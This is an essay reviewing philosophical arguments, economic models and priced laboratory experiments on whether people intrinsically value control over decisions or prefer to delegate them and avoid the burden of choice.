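# Evidence that people prefer to delegate decisions and avoid the burden of choice

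## What it means to value control, and what would count against it

A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant might ask a friend who knows the cuisine to order for both of them. The diner has a decision right, meaning the authority to make a particular decision, but would rather not use it. Patients do something similar when they ask a doctor to pick a treatment, as do savers who pay a manager to invest for them.

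Such cases seem to conflict with the old and widely held idea that people value control over decisions apart from the results it brings. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) attributes this idea to philosophers, psychologists and economists, and an earlier version of the paper (2013) names some of them. John Stuart Mill counted liberty among the elements of well-being. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum hold that the quality of a person's life includes their freedom to choose as well as what they end up with. The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan treat autonomy as an innate human need.

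These claims differ in how they can be tested. Economists usually mean that people want control, and people's choices are good evidence of what they want. Deci and Ryan mean that people need control to do well, and a person can need something without wanting it. Nussbaum means that control belongs to a fully human life, which evidence about behavior could not settle alone. Evidence that people delegate decisions bears most directly on the claim that people want control.

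### Instrumental and intrinsic value

Control has instrumental value when it leads to better results for the person who has it. In *The Significance of Choice*, the philosopher Scanlon (1986) gives the example of ordering in a restaurant. Ordering for oneself is useful because a person's response to the menu usually predicts what they will enjoy. The prediction gets worse if the diner knows little about the food, is drunk or is over-eager to impress the company. If a knowledgeable friend is at the table, the same wish to eat well becomes a reason to let the friend order. Letting someone else order therefore doesn't show whether a diner values control for its own sake, since they may just want a good dinner.

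The intrinsic value of control is what it is worth to a person even when it doesn't change the results. Scanlon describes two non-instrumental values of choice, which he calls demonstrative and symbolic. A choice has demonstrative value when it expresses something about the chooser. Scanlon wants to pick his wife's anniversary present himself, even though she would pick a better one, because the gift then reflects his feelings and his attention to what she likes. Choice has symbolic value where people normally choose for themselves unless they are incompetent, because losing the choice then implies that a person is not competent. For example, a diner might order without help, and eat worse, to avoid admitting ignorance in front of friends.

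Demonstrative value can also be negative. If a friend and a stranger apply for the same job, Scanlon might prefer that the outcome not depend on him, so that it need not reflect his judgment of their merits or the weight he gives to loyalty. He then has a sensible reason to want less control, even if nobody else would make a better appointment.

Economists have a narrower definition that is easier to test. *Intrinsic Preferences for Choice Autonomy* (Freundt, Herz and Kopp, 2023) defines the preference as a desire to make a decision oneself instead of having someone else make it, independent of the decision's instrumental value. If a person likes two options equally, control over the choice has no instrumental value. If they would still pay to choose, control has positive intrinsic value for them. The expected payoff they give up to decide for themselves is called a control premium. If they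 would pay to have someone else choose, control has negative intrinsic value for them.

A payment of that second kind is the clearest possible evidence against the claim, but how much it weakens the claim depends on the version one holds. One good counterexample would refute the view that everybody values every decision right for its own sake, but hardly anyone defends that view, and Bartling and colleagues write only of "certain" decision rights. Refuting the view that most people value most decision rights would take many counterexamples. A more cautious view is that control always has some intrinsic value, which the drawbacks of deciding can outweigh. Ordinary delegation is no evidence against this last view, since a person may value control a little and dislike the stress of deciding more. To test it, a researcher must first remove those drawbacks.

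### Having a choice, making a choice and having a say

A person can want to have a choice without wanting to make it. Walker (2020), in *Value of choice*, a work of medical ethics, gives the example of a patient who does not care which of two very similar antibiotics she takes. She may be content for the doctor to pick, but may still mind if the doctor never offers her the choice, because the omission suggests that the doctor does not see her as a competent equal. She values the opportunity to choose, and she loses none of its symbolic value if she hears the options and then tells the doctor to decide.

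On a rival account, choosing matters because it is how people make their lives their own, so the same patient loses something by delegating. Walker points out that doctors who followed this account strictly would have to insist that competent patients choose, even those who would prefer not to. The same act of delegation can therefore be a problem for one theory of why control matters but not for another.

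Scanlon notes that people can also value "having the choice whether to have the choice", and to different degrees. Somebody who freely hands over a decision has exercised control over who makes it. In *Choosing Not to Choose*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2014) argues that institutions may be acting paternalistically when they insist on a choice from people who do not want to make one. People can therefore delegate willingly and still care a good deal about who gets to delegate. It would be stronger evidence that they don't value control if they gave up the right to take the decision back.

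The course notes for Pomona College's *Philosophy, Politics, & Economics 160* report that the philosopher Gerald Dworkin rejected the assumption that a choice can never be a burden, since anyone can ignore an option they don't want. Scanlon's job case suggests one way this assumption fails. Once a person has the power to make the appointment, stepping aside is also something he does, and the friend may hold it against him.

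People can also want a voice in a decision without wanting the final say. Having a voice means being informed, consulted and heard by whoever makes the decision. In their 1975 research on fair procedures, John Thibaut and Laurens Walker drew a similar line between process control, which is how far people may present evidence before the decision, and decision control (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996, *An integrative framework*). A litigant in front of a judge has process control but not decision control. When a patient asks to be "involved", it is often unclear whether they want a voice or the final say.

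*What Role Do Patients Wish to Play in Treatment Decision Making?* (Kraetschmer, Irvine and Deber, 1996) distinguishes problem solving, which is identifying the one right answer, from decision making, which is selecting the most desired bundle of outcomes. Finding out whether an artery is blocked is problem solving, while judging whether relief from chest pain is worth the risks of an operation is decision making, because it depends on what the patient cares about. A patient can leave the diagnosis entirely to the cardiologist and still make the decision about surgery. If a survey question doesn't separate the two, patients who only defer to expertise will look like they are giving up authority.

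### Delegating, keeping a default and avoiding a decision

Delegation means giving another person, institution or machine the authority to decide on one's behalf. A new employee delegates, for example, if she authorizes an adviser to choose the funds for her retirement savings. How much authority she gives up depends on the terms. Sunstein (2023), in *Second-Order Decisions*, observes that some delegation arrangements include mechanisms of control while others relinquish control entirely. The employee gives up much less authority to an adviser she can overrule or dismiss next week than to a trustee she can never remove.

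A default is what happens if a person makes no choice. For example, an employer might put a worker's savings into a standard fund unless she objects, and she leaves them there. Someone else picked the fund, but she has not given up the right to decide, because she can switch whenever she likes. She may have read about the fund and approved of it, she may trust her employer, or she may never have opened the letter about it.

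Avoiding a decision is different again, because the person need not want anyone else to make it. Anderson (2003), in *The psychology of doing nothing*, reviews research on people who postpone decisions, fail to act or accept the status quo, and groups the behavior into four effects:

- choice deferral, or putting a decision off, for instance to look for more options
- status quo bias, a pull toward whatever is already in place
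- omission bias, a preference for not acting over acting when both carry risks
- inaction inertia, or passing up an offer after missing a similar but better one

An employee who leaves her retirement plan's enrollment form in a drawer for a year has avoided the decision without authorizing anyone else to make it. But if the plan has a default fund, her file will look exactly like that of a colleague who studied that fund and liked it.

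### Work, responsibility and authority

A person who would rather not decide may want to avoid the work of deciding, the responsibility for the result, or the authority itself. Only the last of these bears directly on whether people value control for its own sake.

The work of deciding includes gathering information, comparing options and putting up with the boredom or strain. Sunstein's second-order decisions are strategies for avoiding ordinary decisions, such as adopting a firm rule, taking a small reversible step, flipping a coin or delegating. Many of them aim to save this work, though delegation often moves it to someone else without reducing it. A person who delegates to save work might be just as happy with an assistant who did the research and recommended an option to approve.

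Sunstein calls responsibility "qualitatively different" from the burdens of deciding and the harm from mistakes. People sometimes want responsibility even when others would decide better, and sometimes want to escape it even when others would decide worse. One private reason to escape it is anticipated regret, the expected pain of learning later that a rejected option would have been better. A public reason is blame shifting, which means delegating so that others hold someone else answerable. Sunstein's example is the political thinker Jean Bodin, who defended an independent judiciary partly because it relieves a monarch of responsibility for unpopular but indispensable decisions. The monarch gives up real authority to avoid blame, but nothing in the argument suggests that the monarch dislikes ruling.

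Someone wants to be rid of the authority itself if they would prefer that somebody else decide even if the work were already done and no regret or blame could follow. A pure case is hard to picture, though someone might feel that a decision is not theirs to make, or find it a relief to live under another person's direction. Scanlon's job case is borderline. He wants the outcome not to depend on him, but part of what he wants to avoid is what the outcome would reveal, and that looks more like responsibility.

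Research has difficulty isolating the value of authority because giving it up usually also removes some of the work and responsibility. Even the test with two equally liked options does not fully separate the three. The options are equal in value before the choice, but if they are lotteries, one may pay out and the other not, and a person who picked the wrong one can regret it. A payment to avoid picking might therefore be a payment to avoid regret. Similarly, people who hold on to decisions may distrust the delegate or enjoy the work, without caring about authority at all.

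### Why the question matters politically

One objection to concentrating power in a few hands is that everyone else loses control, which they value even when the results are good. The same objection applies to AI systems that take over decisions. It looks weaker if people willingly give up decisions. That would not weaken other objections, such as the risk that whoever holds the power will abuse it.

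If people prefer to delegate decisions, the case for giving them control is weaker, but how much weaker is less obvious. Scanlon argues that a legitimate institution must have a justification that no one affected by it could reasonably reject, and that people may reasonably demand the ability to shape their lives by choosing under fairly good conditions. He bases this demand on "normalized" values, which are rough shared assumptions about which choices matter, rather than on what each individual wants. For example, it matters a great deal that people choose whom they live with, and much less that they choose what others wear, even though some people would disagree. On this view, a minority who gladly hand over their decisions do not weaken everyone else's claim to keep theirs. But if nearly everybody gladly handed over a certain kind of decision, the shared assumption about those decisions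 would be harder to defend.

### The kinds of evidence

Researchers have approached the question with several methods, and each leaves something out:

- Priced experiments, in which people give up money to keep or shed a decision, can hold the results constant and so isolate intrinsic value, but the stakes are small and may be a poor guide to choices about surgery or government.
- Experiments on option sets vary how many alternatives people face and can show whether extra options put them off choosing, but a diner who wants a shorter menu may still want to order from it.
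- Surveys can ask about decisions that no laboratory could stage, such as cancer treatment, but an answer costs nothing and people may read "deciding" in different ways.
- Comparisons of outcomes can show whether people who chose fare better or worse afterwards than people who did not, but faring better without a choice is not the same as wanting to be without it.
- Market and usage records show what people do with their own money and their own tasks, but a kept default may be inertia, and a fee to a manager may buy better returns or a free weekend.

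Freundt and colleagues argue that, in most circumstances, neither surveys nor observational records can be used to measure the instrumental value of a decision and subtract it. Nearly every real decision has some instrumental value, and the amount varies with each person's tastes and beliefs. A saver who keeps an adviser for twenty years has made a serious and costly choice, but may have made it only because they believe the adviser is better at picking funds.

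## Theories of why people give up choices

A saver may keep an adviser for years because she trusts the adviser's knowledge, dislikes reading about funds and dreads being responsible for a loss, yet still wish she ran her own affairs. Most theories of why people give up choices focus on one or two of these motives. Combining the motives in a single inequality makes it clearer how much delegation can reveal about the value people place on control.

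### An inequality for delegation

Suppose the saver has to decide what percentage of her savings to put in shares. The best percentage depends on facts about markets and taxes that she doesn't know. Let her loss be the square of the gap between the percentage she picks and the best one, so that missing by four points is four times as bad as missing by two. If she decides alone, her best choice is the average of the percentages she thinks possible. Her expected loss is then the variance of the best percentage, σ².

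The adviser knows the best percentage to hold in shares but earns more when clients hold more, so always chooses a figure b points too high. A saver who delegates loses b². If she cared only about the result, she would delegate whenever b² is smaller than σ², the loss from her own lack of knowledge.

Both terms come from economic models of organizations, in which a boss considers handing a decision to a better-informed subordinate. Bengt Holmström pioneered these models in the 1970s and studied bosses who let the subordinate decide within limits, much as the saver might cap shares at 70 percent. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole later distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which depends on who has the information. In their model, subordinates with more real authority show more initiative, so a boss who delegates may benefit from the subordinate's extra research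 as well as from what the subordinate already knows.

The saver could instead ask for advice and then decide for herself. But she has reason to discount what the adviser tells her, and an adviser who expects this has reason to exaggerate, so she gets only part of the information. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, shows that delegating beats asking for advice as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the delegator's uncertainty. Delegating but keeping a veto usually leaves the delegator worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict is extreme. Giving up the right to take a decision back is therefore weaker evidence that people don't value control than it seems, since it can lead to better results.

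Three more terms cover the remaining motives. Deciding takes time and effort, which cost the saver c. It also makes her responsible for the result, which costs her r in expected regret and blame. If she delegates, she loses v, the intrinsic value of control. With everything in the same units, she delegates when

b² + v < σ² + c + r

The left side is what she loses by delegating, and the right side is what she loses by deciding herself. If the adviser charged a fee, it would be added to the left side.

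Suppose σ² is 10, so her own guess is typically off by about three percentage points, and b² is 3, c is 1, r is 2 and v is 5. Her loss is 8 if she delegates and 13 if she decides, so she delegates, even though she values control (5) more than she dislikes the effort and responsibility combined (3).

An observer who knew all the other numbers could work out that she delegates whenever v is below 10. On seeing her delegate, this observer could conclude that v is below 10, but not whether it is 9, 0 or −4. An observer who didn't know the other numbers could not even conclude that v is below 10. Delegation alone therefore never shows that v is zero or negative.

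Keeping a decision is just as hard to interpret. Suppose the saver knows markets well, so σ² is only 2, and the adviser is greedier, so b² is 9. If c and r stay the same, the saver will decide for herself even if v is −3, meaning she would rather not be in control.

The inequality also assumes that delegating removes all of r. If the saver would blame herself for picking a bad adviser, she keeps some of the responsibility even when she delegates, so she gains less from doing so.

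### Regret and shorter menus

David Bell and, separately, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed regret theory in 1982. They assumed that people's feelings about an outcome depend partly on what a rejected option would have brought, and that people anticipate those feelings when they choose.

In these early versions, large regrets hurt disproportionately more than small ones, which can change what a person picks. For example, a person might choose between 10 for sure and a one-in-ten chance of 100, knowing they will learn either way whether the gamble paid off. Taking the sure 10 carries a one-in-ten chance of missing out on 90, while gambling carries a nine-in-ten chance of missing out on 10. The average miss is 9 either way, but if missing 90 hurts more than nine times as much as missing 10, the person will gamble.

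Sarver (2008), in *Anticipating Regret*, studied which set of options, or menu, people would want to face in the first place. A diner who likes beef better than chicken on average might book a table at a restaurant that serves only beef, because she can't then find out that she should have ordered the chicken. In Sarver's model, regret is proportional to the gap between what a person gets and the best they could have got from the same menu. The value of a menu is

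expected payoff of the chosen option − K × expected gap

where K is the strength of regret.

For example, suppose that option A pays 10 for sure, while option B pays either 16 or 4 with equal chances, and the person will learn afterwards which it was. If only A is on offer, she has nothing to regret and the menu is worth 10. If both are on offer, she has an even chance of missing out on 6 whichever she takes, so the expected gap is 3. If K is 0.5, the menu is then worth 10 − 0.5 × 3 = 8.5. She would pay up to 1.5 to have B taken off the menu, even though B is as good as A on average.

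Adding an option that she would never pick can make her worse off. Suppose option C pays 4 when B pays 16, and 14 when B pays 4. Its average of 9 is below the others, so she doesn't choose it. But C would have been the best choice half the time, which raises the expected gap from 3 to 5 and lowers the value of the menu to 7.5. Sarver's main axiom generalizes this to say that adding an option a person ranks no higher than one already on the menu can never help and may hurt.

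Regret of this kind can affect which restaurant Sarver's diner chooses, but not what she orders there. The option with the highest expected payoff on any menu also has the lowest expected regret, so she orders the same dish as a diner without regrets.

Buturak and Evren (2017), in *Choice overload and asymmetric regret*, add a default that people can keep without considering any regret. Suppose that keeping the default is worth 8. The person in the example will choose for herself from a menu of A and B, which is worth 8.5, but she will keep the default if adding C lowers the menu's value to 7.5. The theory therefore predicts that longer menus push people toward the default. Irons and Hepburn (2007), in *Regret theory and the tyranny of choice*, build Loomes and Sugden's theory into models of search and show that, past some threshold number of options, people who feel regret become worse off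 as the number grows.

This becomes a theory of delegation if we also assume that people regret a delegate's pick less than their own. If the person facing A and B would feel no regret over a friend's pick, then regret adds 1.5 to her r. But she might also regret having asked the friend. Sarver allows for a similar regret in an extension of the model, where people can regret their choice of menu.

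### Effort and temptation

People may also want fewer options just because comparing them takes effort. Ortoleva (2013), in *The price of flexibility*, calls this thinking aversion and models it by subtracting a penalty for thinking from the value of the options on a menu. The penalty is zero when the menu has only one option.

An earlier version of the paper (2008) gives the example of three phone companies that are identical except that one offers 3 calling plans, another 6 and the third 40. Suppose these menus would be worth 20, 25 and 27 to a customer who could compare the plans without effort, and the effort of comparing them reduces these values by 1, 2 and 10. The net values are 19, 23 and 17, so she chooses the company with 6 plans. She likes having more options, but the extra effort of comparing 40 plans outweighs the extra value.

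The mental effort of choosing can come from searching through the options or from working out what one wants. A shop assistant can easily do the searching, but working out whether one would rather have a cheap plan or a flexible one is harder to delegate, because the assistant would first have to ask.

Temptation is another reason to want a shorter menu. In a 2001 model by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, which Sarver compares with regret, a person judges options in advance but will be tempted by some of the worse ones when it is time to choose. Suppose that in the morning a dieter values a salad for lunch at 10 and a burger at 6. If the burger's pull at lunchtime is 3 and the salad has none, she will order the salad, but resisting the burger takes away 3 and leaves her with 7. If the pull is 6, resisting would leave her with 4, so she orders the burger and gets 6. Either way, she would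 be better off at a restaurant without burgers, where she would get the full 10 from the salad.

She might also let a strict friend order for her as a way to control what she does later. Her choice to delegate would then be poor evidence that she doesn't value control.

### Competence and danger

Suzanne Miller's 1979 minimax hypothesis holds that people want control because it lets them limit how bad things can get. They will therefore hand control to someone else if they think that person can limit the danger more reliably. A novice climber, for example, lets the guide set the ropes.

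The delegation inequality is based on average losses and the minimax hypothesis on the worst case, so they can predict different choices. For example, a person who decides alone might lose nothing nine times out of ten and lose 50 the tenth time, while a cautious expert would lose 8 every time. The average loss from deciding alone is 5, which is less than 8, but someone who wants above all to avoid losing 50 will call the expert.

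If the hypothesis were a complete explanation, people would want control only for the safety it brings, and v would be zero. Evidence that people pay to decide when nothing is at risk would suggest that the hypothesis is incomplete, though it might still explain why patients defer to surgeons.

Jerry Burger's 1989 review of research on unwelcome control identified three circumstances in which people react badly to having more of it. They may worry about how they will look to others, they may expect to do worse than someone else would in charge, or the extra control may make an unpleasant event more predictable and so harder to ignore. The first belongs in r, the second is the comparison between b² and σ², and the third is a separate drawback. For example, a patient who can choose the moment of a painful injection may spend the whole morning thinking about it.

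### Options that do harm by being available

In all the accounts so far, a person could in principle avoid the burden of a choice by letting someone suitable make it. Gerald Dworkin's argument in *Is more choice better than less?* (1988) is more troubling because some of the burdens he describes begin as soon as an option exists. Choosing takes time and effort, as in Ortoleva's model, but having a choice also makes people responsible for what they do with it, even if they do nothing.

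Dworkin uses prenatal testing as an example. Parents once could not know before birth whether a child would have a condition such as Down's syndrome. Where testing and abortion are available, having the child becomes partly their choice. In *Dworkin on Choice*, Green records a class discussion of further disadvantages. Other people may press the parents to decide one way or the other, and society may feel less obliged to help them if it sees having the child as their decision.

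In *Against the Right to Die*, the philosopher David Velleman draws on Dworkin and the economist Thomas Schelling to argue that a person can choose perfectly well and still wish that an option had never existed. A night cashier is safer if he can't open the safe, because robbers then have no reason to threaten him. A union leader may get a better deal if she has no power to accept a pay cut. Someone who has been invited to dinner can no longer stay home without refusing the invitation. Velleman fears that an offer of euthanasia could harm even patients who decline it, because others might then expect them to justify staying alive.

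Delegation does little to prevent this kind of harm. Asking someone whether they would like an invitation is usually as awkward as inviting them, and parents who let their doctor decide about a pregnancy have still made a choice that others can question. If Dworkin and Velleman are right, people who don't want to face such choices will often do better to avoid being offered them, for instance by declining a test.

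These cases also provide little evidence about v. The cashier wants to avoid danger, and in a town without robbers he might be pleased if his employer trusted him with the safe.

### Telling the theories apart

Each theory gives a different reason why people avoid choices, so each predicts that a different change would make them willing to choose again.

| Theory | People want to give up a choice when | They should want it back when |
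|---|---|---|
| Informed delegate | the delegate's knowledge outweighs the delegate's bias | they learn what the delegate knows |
| Regret | they expect to learn that a rejected option was better | nobody will reveal how the rejected options turned out |
| Thinking aversion | comparing the options is hard work | someone else compares them and recommends one |
| Temptation | the menu includes something they would rather resist | that one option goes, however many others remain |
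| Minimax | someone else can prevent the worst more reliably | they become as reliable, or the danger passes |
| Dworkin's argument | having the option exposes them to pressure or blame | nobody else knows that they have it |

In the earlier example, if the person will never learn what B paid, she can take A without finding out whether B would have been better. She then has no regret to anticipate, so the menu of A and B should be worth 10 to her again.

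A 2006 experiment by Salgado, which Ortoleva describes, tested a similar prediction. Participants had to choose from 50 lotteries but could first ask a computer to replace them with 5 picked at random, which they would see only after agreeing. Forty-eight percent accepted, even though all 5 might have been bad, compared with 32 percent when the original menu held 25 lotteries. The results were much the same whether or not participants expected to learn afterwards which lottery had been best, which suggests that most who accepted wanted to save effort and few were avoiding regret. Those who accepted gave up options but still made the final choice themselves.

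Regret and temptation can both make people want a shorter menu. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model of temptation, the value of two menus combined lies between their separate values. If options A and B are each worth 10 alone, a menu with both must also be worth 10. In Sarver's model of regret, that menu can be worth less, for example 8.5. A person who would be content with either option alone but dislikes having to choose between them is therefore avoiding something other than temptation.

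The size of the stakes should matter too. If every payoff in the regret example were a hundred times larger, the expected regret would be too, but comparing the options might take no more effort. Thinking aversion therefore predicts that people will mostly give up small decisions, while regret and blame can lead them to give up large ones. Sunstein and the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit describe people using simplifying strategies when very little is at stake, and looking for relief from the burden or the responsibility when a great deal is. These motives are hard to separate in practice because grave decisions, such as the choice between cancer treatments, are often complicated as well.

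## Experiments that price the right to decide

In an experiment, researchers can set the payoffs and check whether people hold on to decisions more than the money justifies.

Several experiments suggest that people value the right to decide, and Bartling and colleagues describe two of them. Ernst Fehr, Holger Herz and Tom Wilkening (2013) found that people were reluctant to hand decisions to a subordinate even when their interests were similar. David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler (2014) paid participants for correct quiz answers and let them rely on either their own answer or someone else's. Participants relied on their own too often.

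People might also keep decisions for themselves because they overrate their own answers or distrust the other person. Freundt and colleagues warn that behavior the payoffs don't explain could reflect something the researchers measured badly or left out, rather than a taste for control. Sebastian Bobadilla-Suarez, Cass Sunstein and Tali Sharot (2017) partly answer this worry, because their participants kept choosing for themselves even when they knew it cost them money.

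Bown, Read and Summers (2003) reported a related finding, the "lure of choice", in which participants liked an option more when it came with a second one, even if the second was plainly worse. For example, someone might prefer a casino with two spinners to a casino with one, although the extra spinner has the same odds and a smaller prize. Savage (2024), in *Replicating the "lure of choice" phenomenon*, notes that nobody had directly replicated this and describes a plan by Chan and Feldman to do so with about 1,000 people. They would count the replication as a success if at least three of the four original scenarios gave a result in the same direction. Even a successful replication would show only that people like to have options, and they might still be happy for someone else to pick.

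### Finding the point of indifference

Bartling and colleagues designed an experiment to rule out overconfidence, distrust and attitudes to risk as explanations. One participant, the principal, starts with the right to run a project, and another, the agent, may take over. Whoever runs the project chooses between two versions of it and sets an effort level from 0 to 100, which is the percentage chance that the project succeeds. In most rounds, one version pays the principal more and the other pays the agent more. Participants pay for effort in points instead of doing real work. In the games where effort costs less, a level of 40 costs 16 points and a level of 50 costs 25.

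The principal names the lowest effort at which she would delegate the project to the agent, without knowing what effort he has chosen. If he has chosen at least that much, he runs the project; otherwise, she does.

The principal's best strategy is to state the lowest effort at which she would willingly delegate. Suppose that is 40. If she asks for 60 and the agent has picked 50, she has to keep the project even though she would rather delegate it. If she asks for 20, she may have to delegate to an agent whose effort she thinks is too low. Her best answer doesn't depend on how much effort she expects the agent to have picked, so her trust in him doesn't affect it.

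She also chooses her own version and effort level before she knows whether she will run the project, so delegating doesn't save her the work of thinking about the decision.

### Taking away the decision

In one of the paper's examples, a successful project earns the principal 220 points in her preferred version and 190 in the agent's, and a failed one earns her 100. Effort sets the percentage chance of success. She would choose an effort of 50 herself and requires at least 40 from the agent. If she keeps the project, she pays 25 points for effort and has an even chance of ending up with 195 or 75. If she delegates and the agent's effort is exactly 40, he pays for it, and she has a 40 percent chance of 190 points and a 60 percent chance of 100. Her minimum of 40 shows that she values these two gambles equally.

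In the second part of the experiment, the principal sees both situations from each of the first part's ten rounds again, now as plain lotteries with no project or delegation. The 20 lotteries come in random order, and the researchers don't tell her that her own choices produced them. For each one, she names the smallest sure payment she would accept instead of playing. A computer then makes a random offer. She receives the offer if it is at least as high as her figure; otherwise, she plays the lottery. Again, her best strategy is to state her true minimum.

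Suppose she would accept 120 points instead of the lottery that came from keeping the project, and 132 instead of the one that came from delegating. She was indifferent between keeping and delegating in the first part, even though delegating gave her a lottery that she values 12 points more. Keeping the project must therefore have given her something else worth 12 points, which Bartling and colleagues take to be the intrinsic value of control:

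value of the lottery from keeping + intrinsic value of control = value of the lottery from delegating

Neither her attitude to risk nor any concern for the other person can explain the difference. Both already affect what she would accept for each lottery, which also pays another participant what the agent would have received. Regret and blame are harder to rule out, because they arise when she decides but not when she only prices a lottery. The 12 points are therefore v minus r in the delegation inequality.

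### Size, stakes and conflict

On average, the 69 principals, mostly students in Zurich, placed a 16.7 percent higher value on the lotteries from delegating than on those from keeping control. The difference in expected payoff was 7.1 percent. The average value of control was positive in all ten games, and people who valued control highly in one game tended to do so in the others.

When each principal's valuations are averaged over the ten games, 83 percent of principals placed a positive value on control, 16 percent placed a negative value on it, and only one person was at zero. Some people with small positive or negative values may still have been indifferent to who decided, because an average of ten slightly noisy measurements will hardly ever be exactly zero.

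When Bartling and colleagues doubled all the payoffs and costs, the value participants placed on control roughly doubled too, so it is not a fixed bonus that would stop mattering in larger decisions.

Control was worth less when the principal and the agent wanted different versions of the project. People have more to gain from control when interests conflict, but the method excludes this instrumental gain. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people are more comfortable making a decision that also suits the other person. If they are right, conflict may not make people like control any less, but it makes them responsible for someone else's loss.

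### Could the result be an error?

The calculation depends on principals setting their limits accurately. If they tended to ask for too much effort, perhaps out of caution, the lotteries from delegating would be too good and control would look more valuable than it is. Bartling and colleagues reply that confusion should make the results noisier without pushing them in one direction. Principals also responded sensibly to the payoffs, raising their limits by 0.74 points for each one-point rise in the best limit for a selfish, risk-neutral player.

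The researchers also checked whether people valued control because they thought they were luckier when they acted themselves. They let principals pay to roll the dice that settled their lotteries, and 91 percent would pay nothing. Principals who were more averse to losses didn't value control more either, so the result is probably not just a reluctance to give up something they already had.

The method could also hide people who strongly dislike deciding. In 15.8 percent of their decisions, principals set the lowest limit allowed, an effort of 1. They were willing to delegate to an agent who made almost no effort, and some might have paid extra to do so. Bartling and colleagues ran further sessions to test this. In these sessions, principals set the lowest limit 31 times, and in 30 of those cases they would pay nothing extra to delegate.

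Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020), in *A Note on Team vs Individual Decision-Making*, repeated the experiment with 60 principals in Cologne and found an average value of control of 17.0 percent, almost the same as in Zurich. They also asked 30 pairs of people to play the principal together. Partners could chat online and had to agree on every decision. Pairs valued control at 17.6 percent on average. In 21 pairs, neither partner reported feeling excluded or giving up on the discussion. These pairs valued control at 8.6 percent, compared with 38.7 percent for the other nine. In four of the ten games, the value for the 21 pairs was not significantly different from zero.

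Buffat and colleagues conclude that pairs who work well together care mostly about the outcome. But talking may instead help people set their limits accurately, and the pairs who got on badly were more likely to settle on a limit before chatting. In that case, part of the 17 percent for individuals may be error after all. Or people who hate sharing decisions may both value control highly and feel excluded when they have to share it. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because only nine pairs got on badly, and they were classified by how they felt afterwards.

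### Independence, power or self-reliance

In *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) distinguish three reasons a person might like control: independence (nobody else decides for them), power (they decide for someone else) and self-reliance (they carry out their own decision). The researchers measured each motive by changing the agent in Bartling and colleagues' experiment, using 274 principals in France and Japan.

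Some principals faced a human agent, as before, so all three motives could affect their choices. Others faced a computer program that chose its effort at random, with no other person involved. These principals could not be seeking power over anyone or independence from anyone, so Ferreira and colleagues attributed all the value they placed on control to self-reliance. In a third group, the program made the decisions but a human received the agent's payoff. The principal's choices affected another person, but no other person could decide for the principal. The difference between the first and third groups therefore measures independence, and the difference between the third and second measures power.

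| Motive | France (points) | Japan (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | −1.1 | −12.1 |
| Power | 5.9 | −9.5 |
| Self-reliance | 36.5 | 40.9 |

Only self-reliance was clearly different from zero. The negative figures for Japan are weak evidence that participants there liked control less when another person was involved.

If people value control mainly because they like to carry out their own decisions, they may mind losing it to a machine as much as to a person. The result also offers little support for a common objection to concentrated power, that people resent being subject to someone else's will. But the experiment is a poor model of political subjection, since the agent was a stranger who could affect one payment and then disappeared. Ferreira and colleagues discuss a different experiment, in which Neri and Rommeswinkel found that independence did matter and power did not.

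The figure for self-reliance is also less certain than it looks, because it is whatever remains when no other person is involved, and so would include any error that affected all the groups equally. Such an error would cancel out in the other two figures, which are differences between groups. Ferreira and colleagues tested one alternative explanation, a dislike of leaving things to chance, and found that it wasn't significant.

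### Asking for a price directly

Freundt and colleagues developed a simpler method and published the full results in *Choosing (not) to choose* (2026). They first looked for two lotteries that each participant liked equally. One lottery had fixed terms, with a 75 percent chance of 1,600 points and a 25 percent chance of 600. The other gave an even chance of 600 points or a larger prize, which a computer adjusted over ten rounds to find the amount that made the two lotteries equally attractive.

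The participant then either chose from this pair or let an anonymous stranger choose. Over another ten rounds, participants sometimes lost points for choosing and sometimes earned a bonus. Those who delegated when choosing would have earned a bonus gave up that bonus to have someone else decide.

Freundt and colleagues found that, of 1,422 people online, 53.8 percent would pay to choose, 19.1 percent would pay nothing either way and 27.1 percent would pay to delegate. On average, people would give up 67 points to choose, or 5 percent of what the lotteries were worth. The median was only 12 points, or less than 1 percent. A minority who valued control highly raised the average.

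The participants who ended up choosing for themselves split almost evenly between the two lotteries, with 49.3 percent picking the first and 50.7 percent the second. This suggests that the lotteries were about equally attractive, so people had little reason to pay to get a particular one. People who said they trusted others less were also no more willing to pay.

In another version, a coin toss replaced the stranger. The average price people would pay to choose fell by half but stayed above zero, and 46.7 percent would still pay. About half the value of choosing therefore seems to depend on the alternative being another person's decision, which fits poorly with the finding in France and Japan that independence hardly matters.

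### People who would pay not to choose

The 27.1 percent who would pay to delegate would give up 119 points on average, or 9 percent of the lotteries' value. Careless answers do not explain all of these cases, since 21.8 percent would still pay among the half of participants with the most consistent choices. In a laboratory version with higher stakes, 22.8 percent of students would pay to delegate.

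*The Value of Choice* reports less desire for control in a large sample of the German population. Participants could take a lottery the researchers had selected or choose between two others. The researchers estimate that the average participant would pay to avoid the extra choice, but that about 41 percent valued having it.

| Experiment | If people gave up the choice | Valued control positively | Valued control negatively |
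|---|---|---|---|
| Bartling and colleagues | an agent ran the project | 83% | 16% |
| Ferreira and colleagues | a person or a program ran the project | 89% | at most 11% |
| Freundt and colleagues, online | a stranger picked a lottery | 54% | 27% |
| Freundt and colleagues, students | another student picked a lottery | 46% | 23% |
| *The Value of Choice* | they got a preselected lottery | 41% | at most 59% |

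The results may differ because giving up the choice saved people more work in some experiments than in others. In the project experiments, principals had to make a decision whether or not they delegated, and very few disliked control. In the lottery experiments, people who gave up the choice had one fewer decision to make, and dislike of control was more common. This explanation is only a guess, because the experiments also differ in other ways. If it is right, many people who pay not to choose would be content to have control as long as it took no effort.

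Other motives could explain the payments. Participants in Freundt and colleagues' experiment learned their lottery's outcome at the end, so some may have delegated to avoid regret. Others may have wanted chance to settle the matter and used the stranger's choice as a random draw. In an earlier version of the paper, Freundt and colleagues point out that 29 percent of participants in a 2017 experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva paid to have a coin choose between two lotteries, which is close to their own figure of 27.1 percent. They acknowledge that their experiment can't separate a dislike of choosing from a liking for chance.

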